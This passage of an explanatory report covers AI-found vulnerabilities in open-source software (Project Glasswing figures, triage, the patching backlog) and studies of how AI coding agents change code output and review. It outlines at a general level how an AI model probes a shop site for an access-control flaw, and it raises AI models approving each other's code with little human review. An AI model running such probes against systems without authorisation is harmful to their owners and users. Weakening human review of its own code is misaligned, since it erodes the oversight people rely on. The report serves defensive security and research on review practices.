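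Most AI-written code, however, has no formal specification to prove it against. Nobody seems to have measured the exact share, but Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files on GitHub and 120,000 Dafny files, or roughly 3,300 to one. De Moura counts over 8,000 GitHub projects that contain Lean code. Some of those projects are mathematics, and companies verify code they don't publish, so these figures give only a rough idea of how rare verified software is.

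Making proofs easier to produce doesn't necessarily make specifications easier to write. A compression format stays the same for decades and millions of programs use it, so it is worth specifying carefully once and then letting AI rewrite the code as often as people like. But the shop's website changes every week, and much of the work is deciding what it should do. Some requirements are also hard to state formally, such as that Philipp's messaging program look acceptable and respond smoothly, which no proof covers.

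Verification can therefore become routine in some kinds of software while barely changing the total number of bugs. At the shop, AI had raised output to 400,000 lines, and 400 defects escaped each year. If proofs removed every defect from a typical 5% of that code, 380 would still escape. The benefit would be greater if the 5% included the login system, where a single mistake can expose every customer's orders.

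## Searches for unknown bugs in widely used software

Most of the software people depend on has no proof of correctness, so people have to search for its remaining bugs. AI models became very good at this in 2026. They have found many thousands of real vulnerabilities, some in programs that specialists had tested for years. But in open-source projects, the people who have to check and fix these bugs have fallen far behind.

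### How a search works

An AI model searches for bugs in much the same way as a human security researcher. In an online shop's code, for example, the model would first map the code and note which parts handle data that a stranger could control, such as the order page, which takes a customer number from the web address. It might then guess that the page never checks that the number belongs to the logged-in customer. To test this, the model runs a private copy of the website with two invented customers, logs in as one and requests the other's orders. If they appear, it repeats the test from a clean start and looks for signs that the developers already know about the flaw. Finally, it writes a report with the steps to reproduce the flaw, a severity rating and perhaps a patch.

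Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes software that has Claude map the code, start agents to scan it, triage what they find and then write the reports.

The test matters most, because a working demonstration proves the flaw is real. Some hypotheses never lead to one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces before triage, so a count of candidates includes some mistaken guesses.

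### From one flaw to more than 100,000

In 2024, Google's security team Project Zero reported the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The model, working inside an agent called Big Sleep, found the flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. For most of 2025, announcements of AI-found vulnerabilities still came in single or double digits.

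The number of flaws found then rose quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities that partners found between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

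These totals count different things, so the ratio between them is a poor measure of how much the models improved. The February figure covers only high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, while the October figure includes minor flaws in companies' private code. More than 33,000 of the flaws in the October total were rated high or critical, about three times as many as in May. But more organisations were also searching by then, including about 150 that Anthropic added in June, according to CyberScoop.

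The partners' results are also hard for outsiders to check. They come from a survey of only some partners, which is why Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Companies also often fix their own software without disclosing the bugs.

### What happened to 23,019 candidates

Anthropic publishes how many findings from its scans of open-source projects reach each stage. By May 22, 2026, its Mythos Preview model had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real vulnerabilities and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical in severity.

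Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 include some that nobody had assessed, because some maintainers asked for the raw findings. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed ones.

If high or critical vulnerabilities are as common among the unassessed candidates as among the assessed ones, the 6,202 contain about 3,870 of them (6,202 × 0.624). The true number may be lower. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the firms probably didn't review a random sample. If they started with the most promising candidates, the rest will contain a higher proportion of false alarms.

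The model was worse at judging severity than at judging whether a bug was real. Echo looked at 27 findings that had received a CVE record, which is an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had overstated the severity of 13 and understated the severity of one. It rated eight critical, but only one of those ratings held up. It warned that one flaw, in a program called Temporal Server, could let an attacker take control of other customers' work. The maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such facts about how people use a program are often missing from its code.

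Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November. This table covers findings of every severity:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between May and November, the share of reported bugs with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. For every new patch, there were 28 new candidates and between six and seven new reports. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports as of May but only 71% as of November, which suggests that they were struggling even to answer them, although some of the reports in the November count were very recent.

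Reporting bugs to maintainers is also a bottleneck. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that those firms had reviewed. Another 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without an independent check. Some confirmed findings were already known and didn't need a report, but Anthropic says it is holding back many others because it lacks the capacity to report them.

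### Doubts about the figures

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) said of the May figures that there was "something fishy about the data". He noted that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results without releasing the details.

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched vulnerability without helping attackers. Instead, its public ledger lists a long code calculated from the details of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that they are unchanged. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding by the time it published the code. The ledger may also give an earlier date, but that date comes from the company's own records. A match doesn't show that the finding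 is correct, and most candidates aren't in the ledger.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between September and November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes, for a total of 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this with Anthropic's figures and found that VulnCheck had counted only the ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported vulnerability for which maintainers have released a patch. It is the better measure of how many have been fixed, though it is still small compared with 5,087.

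VulnCheck also doubts that 94.2% of findings can be real when the ledger marks more than 1,600 as duplicates. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counts a duplicate report of a real bug as real. It also counts real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The percentage therefore overstates how many useful new reports maintainers get, and it covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed.

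VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited the flaws in only 2 of the 442 CVE records it attributes to Anthropic. One was an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. The low number is some evidence that most of the findings are not urgent. But private reporting is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers learn of them, so it could also mean that such reporting is working.

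### Why patches lag

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and many reports were newer than that. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing the fix, so Anthropic may miss their patches. Many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

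By November, the 1,596 bugs reported by May 22 were all more than five months old, so the first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those bugs, about three in five would still have been unpatched. Unannounced fixes and bugs that maintainers chose not to fix probably account for some of the rest, but overload also seems to account for a large part.

Companies that repair their own code do much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and fixing company code, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. These companies have paid staff and don't need to coordinate with strangers. Careful reporting may also help. Cornelißen runs a small AI search that checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. The search has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and he says that 80%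 are now fixed. But it is too small to cause the overload that Anthropic is causing, so its results don't show that better reports alone would clear the backlog.

Larger efforts to help with repairs are under way. The software company Red Hat has fixed 400 vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The US government started a clearinghouse in July to share and patch flaws found by AI, according to Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Red Hat's fixes help, but Anthropic alone knows of more than ten times as many reported bugs without a patch.

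A patch protects only the people who install it. Maintainers have released the 629 patches in the November figures, but many users may not have installed them yet. Anthropic warns that such delays are becoming more dangerous because models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. It advises developers to release fixes sooner and make updates as easy as possible to install, and it advises companies' network defenders to spend less time testing patches before installing them. It also recommends protections that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

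### How large was the gain in 2026?

The surge in findings could mean that models suddenly became much better at finding bugs or that people suddenly spent much more on looking for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a vulnerability and exploiting it as separate abilities.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

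Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding bugs that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at 21 organisations' published vulnerabilities. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good, and nobody knows how much more it finds than they do for the same money.

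Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds more than other models. The public evidence doesn't establish his claim either. The security company Aisle claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, but recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a million-line program.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which bugs matter. A model that can build a working attack can test whether a suspected bug is real, which leaves less for people to check. I find the claim about false alarms more convincing than the one about judgement, because Mythos Preview often overstated severity in Echo's sample, though earlier models may have been even worse.

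### Is the supply running out?

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox web browser using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 using Claude Opus 4.6. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* reports that Firefox security fixes from all sources rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6, and then to 423 in April.

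Firefox can't have become ten times as buggy in two versions, so most of the 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview were probably there during the earlier search with Opus 4.6. If so, the earlier search missed at least ten vulnerabilities for each one it found, a catch rate below about 9%. This bound applies to the search and not necessarily to the model's ability, since Mozilla may have used Opus 4.6 much less intensively than Mythos Preview. Still, a good search can reveal how much an earlier one missed, and a search with the next model might do the same for Mythos Preview.

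A program that nobody changes has a finite number of bugs, so repeated searches should eventually find fewer. The best evidence would be counts from searches of Firefox 151 and later versions with the same model and the same effort, but Mozilla doesn't seem to have published any. If the 271 vulnerabilities found in the first search were 80% of those the model could find, 68 would have remained, and an equally good second search would have found about 54 of them, plus some in new code. If the second search had found another 271, that would have meant the first had barely reduced the number left to find.

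The small data-transfer program curl runs on an enormous number of devices and is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview in May. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, and after hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

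This suggests that searching a small, well-kept program can find most of the bugs that current models are able to find in it. Earlier searches had not found all of them in curl. Anthropic later sent the project more reports, and by November the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, again of low severity. These figures come from VulnCheck, which relied on a post by Stenberg.

### What maintainers say

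Maintainers' first experience of AI bug reports was mostly bad. In July 2025, Stenberg complained about worthless AI reports in "Death by a thousand slops". In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* still described AI agents as a burden on volunteers, although Aisle's agent had by then found three real flaws in OpenSSL, the encryption library that protects much of the internet's traffic.

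AI bug reports have since improved a great deal, at least those from the best systems. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov, who works on OpenSSL, as saying that AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He now considers Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed raw output, as good as people's and sometimes better. When a report includes a working attack, an engineer can verify it immediately.

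Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links this change to the rise in CyberGym scores and cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as an example of maintainers now receiving high-quality reports. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and one message can't represent the experience of thousands of kernel developers. Still, Anthropic's public list of findings includes at least two high-severity flaws in the kernel, whose code is among the most intricate and closely reviewed.

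The number of reports has itself become a problem. Even worthless reports take time to dismiss, and correct ones take longer because somebody has to design, test and release a fix. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate bugs and had reviewed only about 6,000, so it began offering maintainers the unreviewed reports through a free service called OSS Scanner. Maintainers who use it have to do the triage themselves, so Anthropic recommends it only for teams that can already keep up with serious, verified reports.

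Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 high and critical findings in 48 projects from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 ready to disclose, 11 real but duplicates of other findings or known issues, and one wrong. Of the 34 curl reports whose outcome VulnCheck describes, the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine. Their acceptance rate was much lower, at 24% of the reports they had decided on.

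Part of the difference is in what people count as a vulnerability. A tester asks whether the reported behaviour is real, while a maintainer also asks whether the program was supposed to prevent it. Another reason may be that curl has few bugs left. When a scanner raises false alarms at a steady rate, a larger share of its reports are wrong if there are few real bugs to find, as with reviewers of mostly correct code. The most carefully maintained projects could therefore get the highest share of false reports.

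Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche" of reports. This saves them the work of handling each report privately, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

### Estimating what is left

None of these campaigns provides a catch rate. The 271 vulnerabilities found in Firefox could be 90% of those present or 10%, because nobody knows how many there were. The 94.2% in Anthropic's figures is a kind of precision, so it doesn't measure the catch rate either.

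Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, capture–recapture, also works for bugs if two searches examine the same version of a program separately.

Suppose the first search finds 50 bugs, the second finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second search found 20 of the first one's 50, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all the bugs, and it found 40, there must be about 100:

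**estimated total = 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100**

Together the searches found 70 different bugs, so about 30 remain. Sequential sampling relies on falling counts, while capture–recapture relies on the overlap.

The estimate assumes that a bug found by one search is no more likely than any other bug to be found by the second. In practice, some bugs are easier for everyone. This program would produce exactly the same two lists:

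| | Present | First search | Second search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 40 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Hard bugs | 160 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The program has 200 bugs, twice the estimate, so the searches have missed 130 rather than 30, and their combined catch rate is 35% rather than 70%. Using two AI models is likely to cause this kind of underestimate, because models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve. Bugs that neither model can detect would make the underestimate worse. The estimate will be too high if two teams agree to search different parts of a program, because they will find few of the same bugs.

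AI searches appear to find many of the same bugs. VulnCheck predicted in June that other researchers using AI would independently discover much of Anthropic's backlog. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 findings that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of its reports described the same bugs as others it had sent.

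These overlaps can't be used to estimate the total number of bugs. VulnCheck treats the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger as evidence that outsiders are finding the bugs first, but the ledger's definition of a duplicate includes bugs that Anthropic had found twice. Repeated findings from one organisation may only show that its searches keep turning up the same easy bugs. For a usable estimate, two organisations would need to search the same version of the same program without sharing results, then compare their complete lists.

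### Human-written code and AI-written code

People wrote most of the code searched, much of it before AI coding tools existed. The results are strong evidence that models can find bugs in large, complex programs, where a bug may depend on several distant parts of the code. They provide little evidence about AI-written code, because none of them cover it separately and a model may be worse at finding the kinds of bugs it tends to write.

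The patching backlog in open-source software also applies only partly to AI-written code. An old open-source library may have two volunteers maintaining it, while a company whose developers generate code with AI can usually have the same developers, or the same AI, fix it. But the volunteers' backlog still affects AI-written programs, which use open-source libraries just as human-written ones do. If a shop's new website relies on a library with an unpatched flaw, its customers are exposed even if every line the model wrote is correct.

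## Studies and surveys across many companies and projects

When programmers start using AI agents, they write far more code but release only a little more software. Reviewers in companies now spend longer on each change and comment more, while reviewers in open-source AI projects comment less per line than they did in 2024. The evidence conflicts most on whether more defects reach users.

### From lines written to software released

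*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of tools in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, an interactive agent edits files while the developer supervises, and an autonomous agent takes a whole task and submits a pull request.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because developers who don't appear to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's weekly output had changed from that developer's own earlier average. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. (A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program.)

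| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests opened | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |

The paper's headline figure of 30% more releases is the sum of the first two rows. It includes nothing for autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

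The 741% increase is an average of individual percentages, so people who previously wrote little have a large influence on it. It doesn't mean that these developers together produced eight times as much code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

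People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look effective. To test this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two non-AI tools. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, raised commits by 23%. Interactive agents raised them by 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the effect.

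The figures for releases are less reliable. They cover only the small minority of developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. The effect also varied greatly by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were 1% or less.

### Is review the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, but they didn't measure how long reviews took or how thorough they were. They inferred the bottleneck from a model of production in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with a fixed amount of human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A, the next stage's output grows by a factor

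**G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

The researchers chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files touched. Using 1.54 as A then gives 1.30 times as many commits. Repeating this for pull requests and projects gives 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even with infinite code, the formula would give only about 9.5% more releases. In this model, writing even more code barely increases releases unless people, or better tools, can also do more at the later stages.

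The human effort in the model includes design, coordination and the developer's own checking as well as review by others. Based on the table, review by others appears to explain little of the loss. Most of the loss comes before a developer opens a pull request, which is when a colleague would normally start reviewing. With interactive agents, the gain falls from 741% for lines to 65% for pull requests opened and 20% for releases. With autocomplete, the gain is down to 11% by the time the pull request is opened, which leaves very little for review to reduce. The researchers acknowledge that part of the early drop may come from wordier code.

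The paper sometimes says the pattern is "consistent with" human bottlenecks, but elsewhere it states outright that bottlenecks are the reason for the smaller gains. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from Demirer's business school, calls them "the culprit". The study makes a good case that writing code is no longer the main limit on releasing software, but it doesn't establish that review is now the main limit.

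Some of the additional software also has hardly any users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. A bug in an app with few users does little harm, so the number of escaped defects could rise faster than the damage they cause.

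### Slower reviews and steady bug reports

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) observed code reviews using data from Jellyfish, which sells software that companies use to track their engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. It uses difference-in-differences to compare companies that had adopted AI tools with those that adopted them later or not at all.

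After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of completed tasks didn't increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton considered whether each task had become bigger, but the predicted time to complete a task hadn't changed. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

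Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a newer version from November, with data up to August 2026 from 655 companies:

| After adopting coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Completed tasks | +14% (borderline significance) |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
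| Work spent on coding | −23% |
| Work spent on reviewing | +43% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

If bug reports per developer stayed level while the code grew by 44%, reports per line fell by about 31%. By this measure, the companies met the demanding standard of keeping the total number of escaped defects constant. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams approve AI code without reading it properly. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper, and now describes review as a safeguard working under a heavy load.

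The companies seem to have managed this mainly by increasing the work they put into review about as fast as the code grew. They can't do that for long. A team of ten developers that spends the equivalent of three full-time jobs on review would need 4.3 for 44% more code, which it could manage by coding less. For four times as much code, it would need 12, more than the whole team. Most of the companies (79%) had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so hiring more people might not help quickly.

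Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341%. These figures depend heavily on the simulation model, but they show why managers will want faster reviews. Woodruff worries that companies will speed up review by letting AI models approve each other's work, which would appear as progress on a dashboard.

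The finding on bugs has limits. Woodruff points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for the study said AI-generated changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior developer to approve such code. Bug reports also leave out defects that nobody has noticed yet, which may include recent ones. Company-wide averages can also hide how review changes within a team. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies those changes more closely at a single company.

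Jellyfish itself reports more positive results in *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, which covers more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that pull requests were increasing while cycle times were falling. Cycle time usually means the time from starting a change to delivering it, so it can fall even when review slows down. For example, if coding drops from 30 hours to 15 and review rises from 10 hours to 15.6, the total falls from 40 hours to 30.6. Jellyfish also describes its results as correlations, which are weaker evidence about AI's effect than Chen and Stratton's comparison over time.

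### How many changes a person reviews

Outsiders can count how many changes get reviewed in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) did this for 2,135 projects run by organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

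By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use, such as a label that a coding agent adds automatically. The true share is higher, since many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

The researchers treated 42 "fleet" accounts separately. Each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, typically with automation but not necessarily AI.

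| Source of the merged change | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts, no sign of AI | 78% | 79% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Other accounts, signs of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 48% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

AI-assisted changes were somewhat less likely to be reviewed than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points over the period. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few projects that merge a large number of AI-assisted changes seem to cause most of it.

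Across all three groups, the share of merged changes with a human review fell from 77% to 68%. Nearly all of the fall comes from fleet accounts, which merged a growing share of the changes. The size of the fall also depends on which projects are in the sample. Among the 332 projects that were active throughout, the share barely changed, from 77% in March 2024 to 78% in June 2026, but the number of unreviewed changes still rose by about a third because these projects merged more changes.

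A formal review can be a single click on "approve", so Bodkin and colleagues also counted comments. Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, mostly because changes got larger. The average reviewed change without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, and AI-assisted changes averaged about 770. Comments per reviewed change fell less, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers now leave about as many comments on a 770-line change as on a 600-line one, which is worrying because the experiments on review found that reviewers miss more bugs in larger changes.

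Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful reading, because agents may fix small problems before a person sees the code, and the line counts include automatically generated files. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention, which seems about right. They argue for auditing whether developers understand their own AI-written code, so they have a stake in the result, but they also report the weightings that weaken it.

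In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found a similar decline but doubts that agents caused it. The study compared 669 developers, before and after agents arrived in their projects, with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Developers who worked with agents tested slightly more and wrote 77% longer descriptions, but reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. However, if developers in the comparison projects were using AI without labelling it, the study would understate AI's effect on review.

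The trend in companies is the opposite. In the data that Chen and Stratton used, comments per change rose by 39% while the size of changes grew by only about 6%, so comments per line rose too. A company can tell its programmers to spend more time reviewing, whereas an open-source project often depends on volunteers.

An analysis of 1.02 million pull requests found that AI review sped up decisions without improving the quality of review. This suggests that AI reviewers are not making up for the lost human attention, though they could in principle.

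### Incidents and reverts

Two companies that sell engineering analytics differ widely on what happens after a change is merged. Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 243%. Jellyfish finds that the share of pull requests that developers reverted rose only from 0.61% to 0.65%.

An incident is a failure in a running service, such as an outage, and a revert undoes a merged change. The Faros figure means 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request, while the Jellyfish figure means four more reverts per 10,000 pull requests. Both could be accurate, because many defects cause an incident or a bug report but no revert.

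Developers usually revert a change when it breaks something obvious soon after they merge it. If an online shop's new order page crashed for everyone, somebody would revert the change within the hour. But if the page let customers read strangers' orders, months might pass before anyone noticed. By then other code would depend on the page, so the developers would repair it with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the revert rate would stay the same.

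Suppose 500 of 10,000 pull requests have defects, and 61 of those fail immediately and get reverted. The other 439 have slow or hidden defects. If AI doubles that number to 878, the total number of defective pull requests rises to 939, but the revert rate is still 0.61%. AI-written code could plausibly get worse in this way, since agents that run their own code remove more of the immediate failures than the hidden ones.

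Faros's measure, incidents per pull request, is closer to what users experience, but an overloaded server or an old bug can cause an incident unrelated to new code. Companies may also get better at recording incidents, which would raise the count. And if each pull request contains more code, incidents per pull request will rise even when defects per line don't. The ratio alone can't separate AI's effect from other changes at the same companies.

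The size of the increase is also hard to reconcile with the Harvard study. If pull requests rose by 36% and incidents per pull request by 243%, a company would have about 4.7 times as many incidents, yet Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports. The studies cover different companies, and bug reports and outages are different measures. But the Harvard study compares adopters with non-adopters, so it is better evidence of whether AI caused a change. Both vendors also stand to gain from their results, since an alarming result gives managers a reason to buy monitoring and a reassuring one suits customers who have already spent heavily on AI.

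LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes another study, from the University of Chicago, in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in short-run reverts. That comparison involved 24 companies using the agent and only eight others, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase. It would also have missed defects that took longer to appear.

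Automated test results suggest some improvement during 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million runs in August on CircleCI, a commercial service that builds and tests code automatically. The success rate had recovered from a five-year low on main branches, the shared versions into which developers merge finished work, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Yet most teams weren't delivering any faster. Activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes before merging them, had grown by 40% since the first quarter. Developers therefore seem to be getting better at fixing the failures that tests detect, while unfinished work accumulates on feature branches.

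### What developers say they do

Surveys can show how people work, but not how many defects are missed, since respondents don't know about the ones nobody has found. In a LeadDev survey of 377 people, 47% said that agents review the code they wrote, and 45% called review capacity the main bottleneck. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think they need more review.

With a random sample of this size, each percentage could be off by about five points. The real uncertainty is larger because people who answer a survey from a publication for engineering managers are not a random sample of programmers. Still, the second answer is consistent with the longer review times that Chen and Stratton measured.

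The first answer suggests that same-model review is already common. It doesn't show whether a person or a different model also reads the code before the team merges it, which matters because an agent may overlook its own mistakes when it reviews code it wrote.

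## Two companies where AI writes and reviews most code

Data from two companies give more detail than averages across hundreds of companies, which don't show what code changes people stopped reading or what replaced their reading. He and colleagues studied the internal records of an unnamed mid-sized software company, and Anthropic has published figures about its own engineers. At both companies, AI writes most of the code and does much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers undo hasn't risen at either, but that isn't enough to tell whether more defects reach users.

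### A target of twice the output

In June 2025, the unnamed company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company put no limit on how much they could use its AI coding tools. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. The announcement itself had little effect, but developers' output rose when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimate that AI increased output by about 50%.

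The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. This suggests that developers did not simply split the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to deal with, and the changes were longer. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI:

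| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

There were 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65 even though their share fell, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99, while their share roughly tripled.

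The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but three a month looks like a limit on how many changes people had time to read closely.

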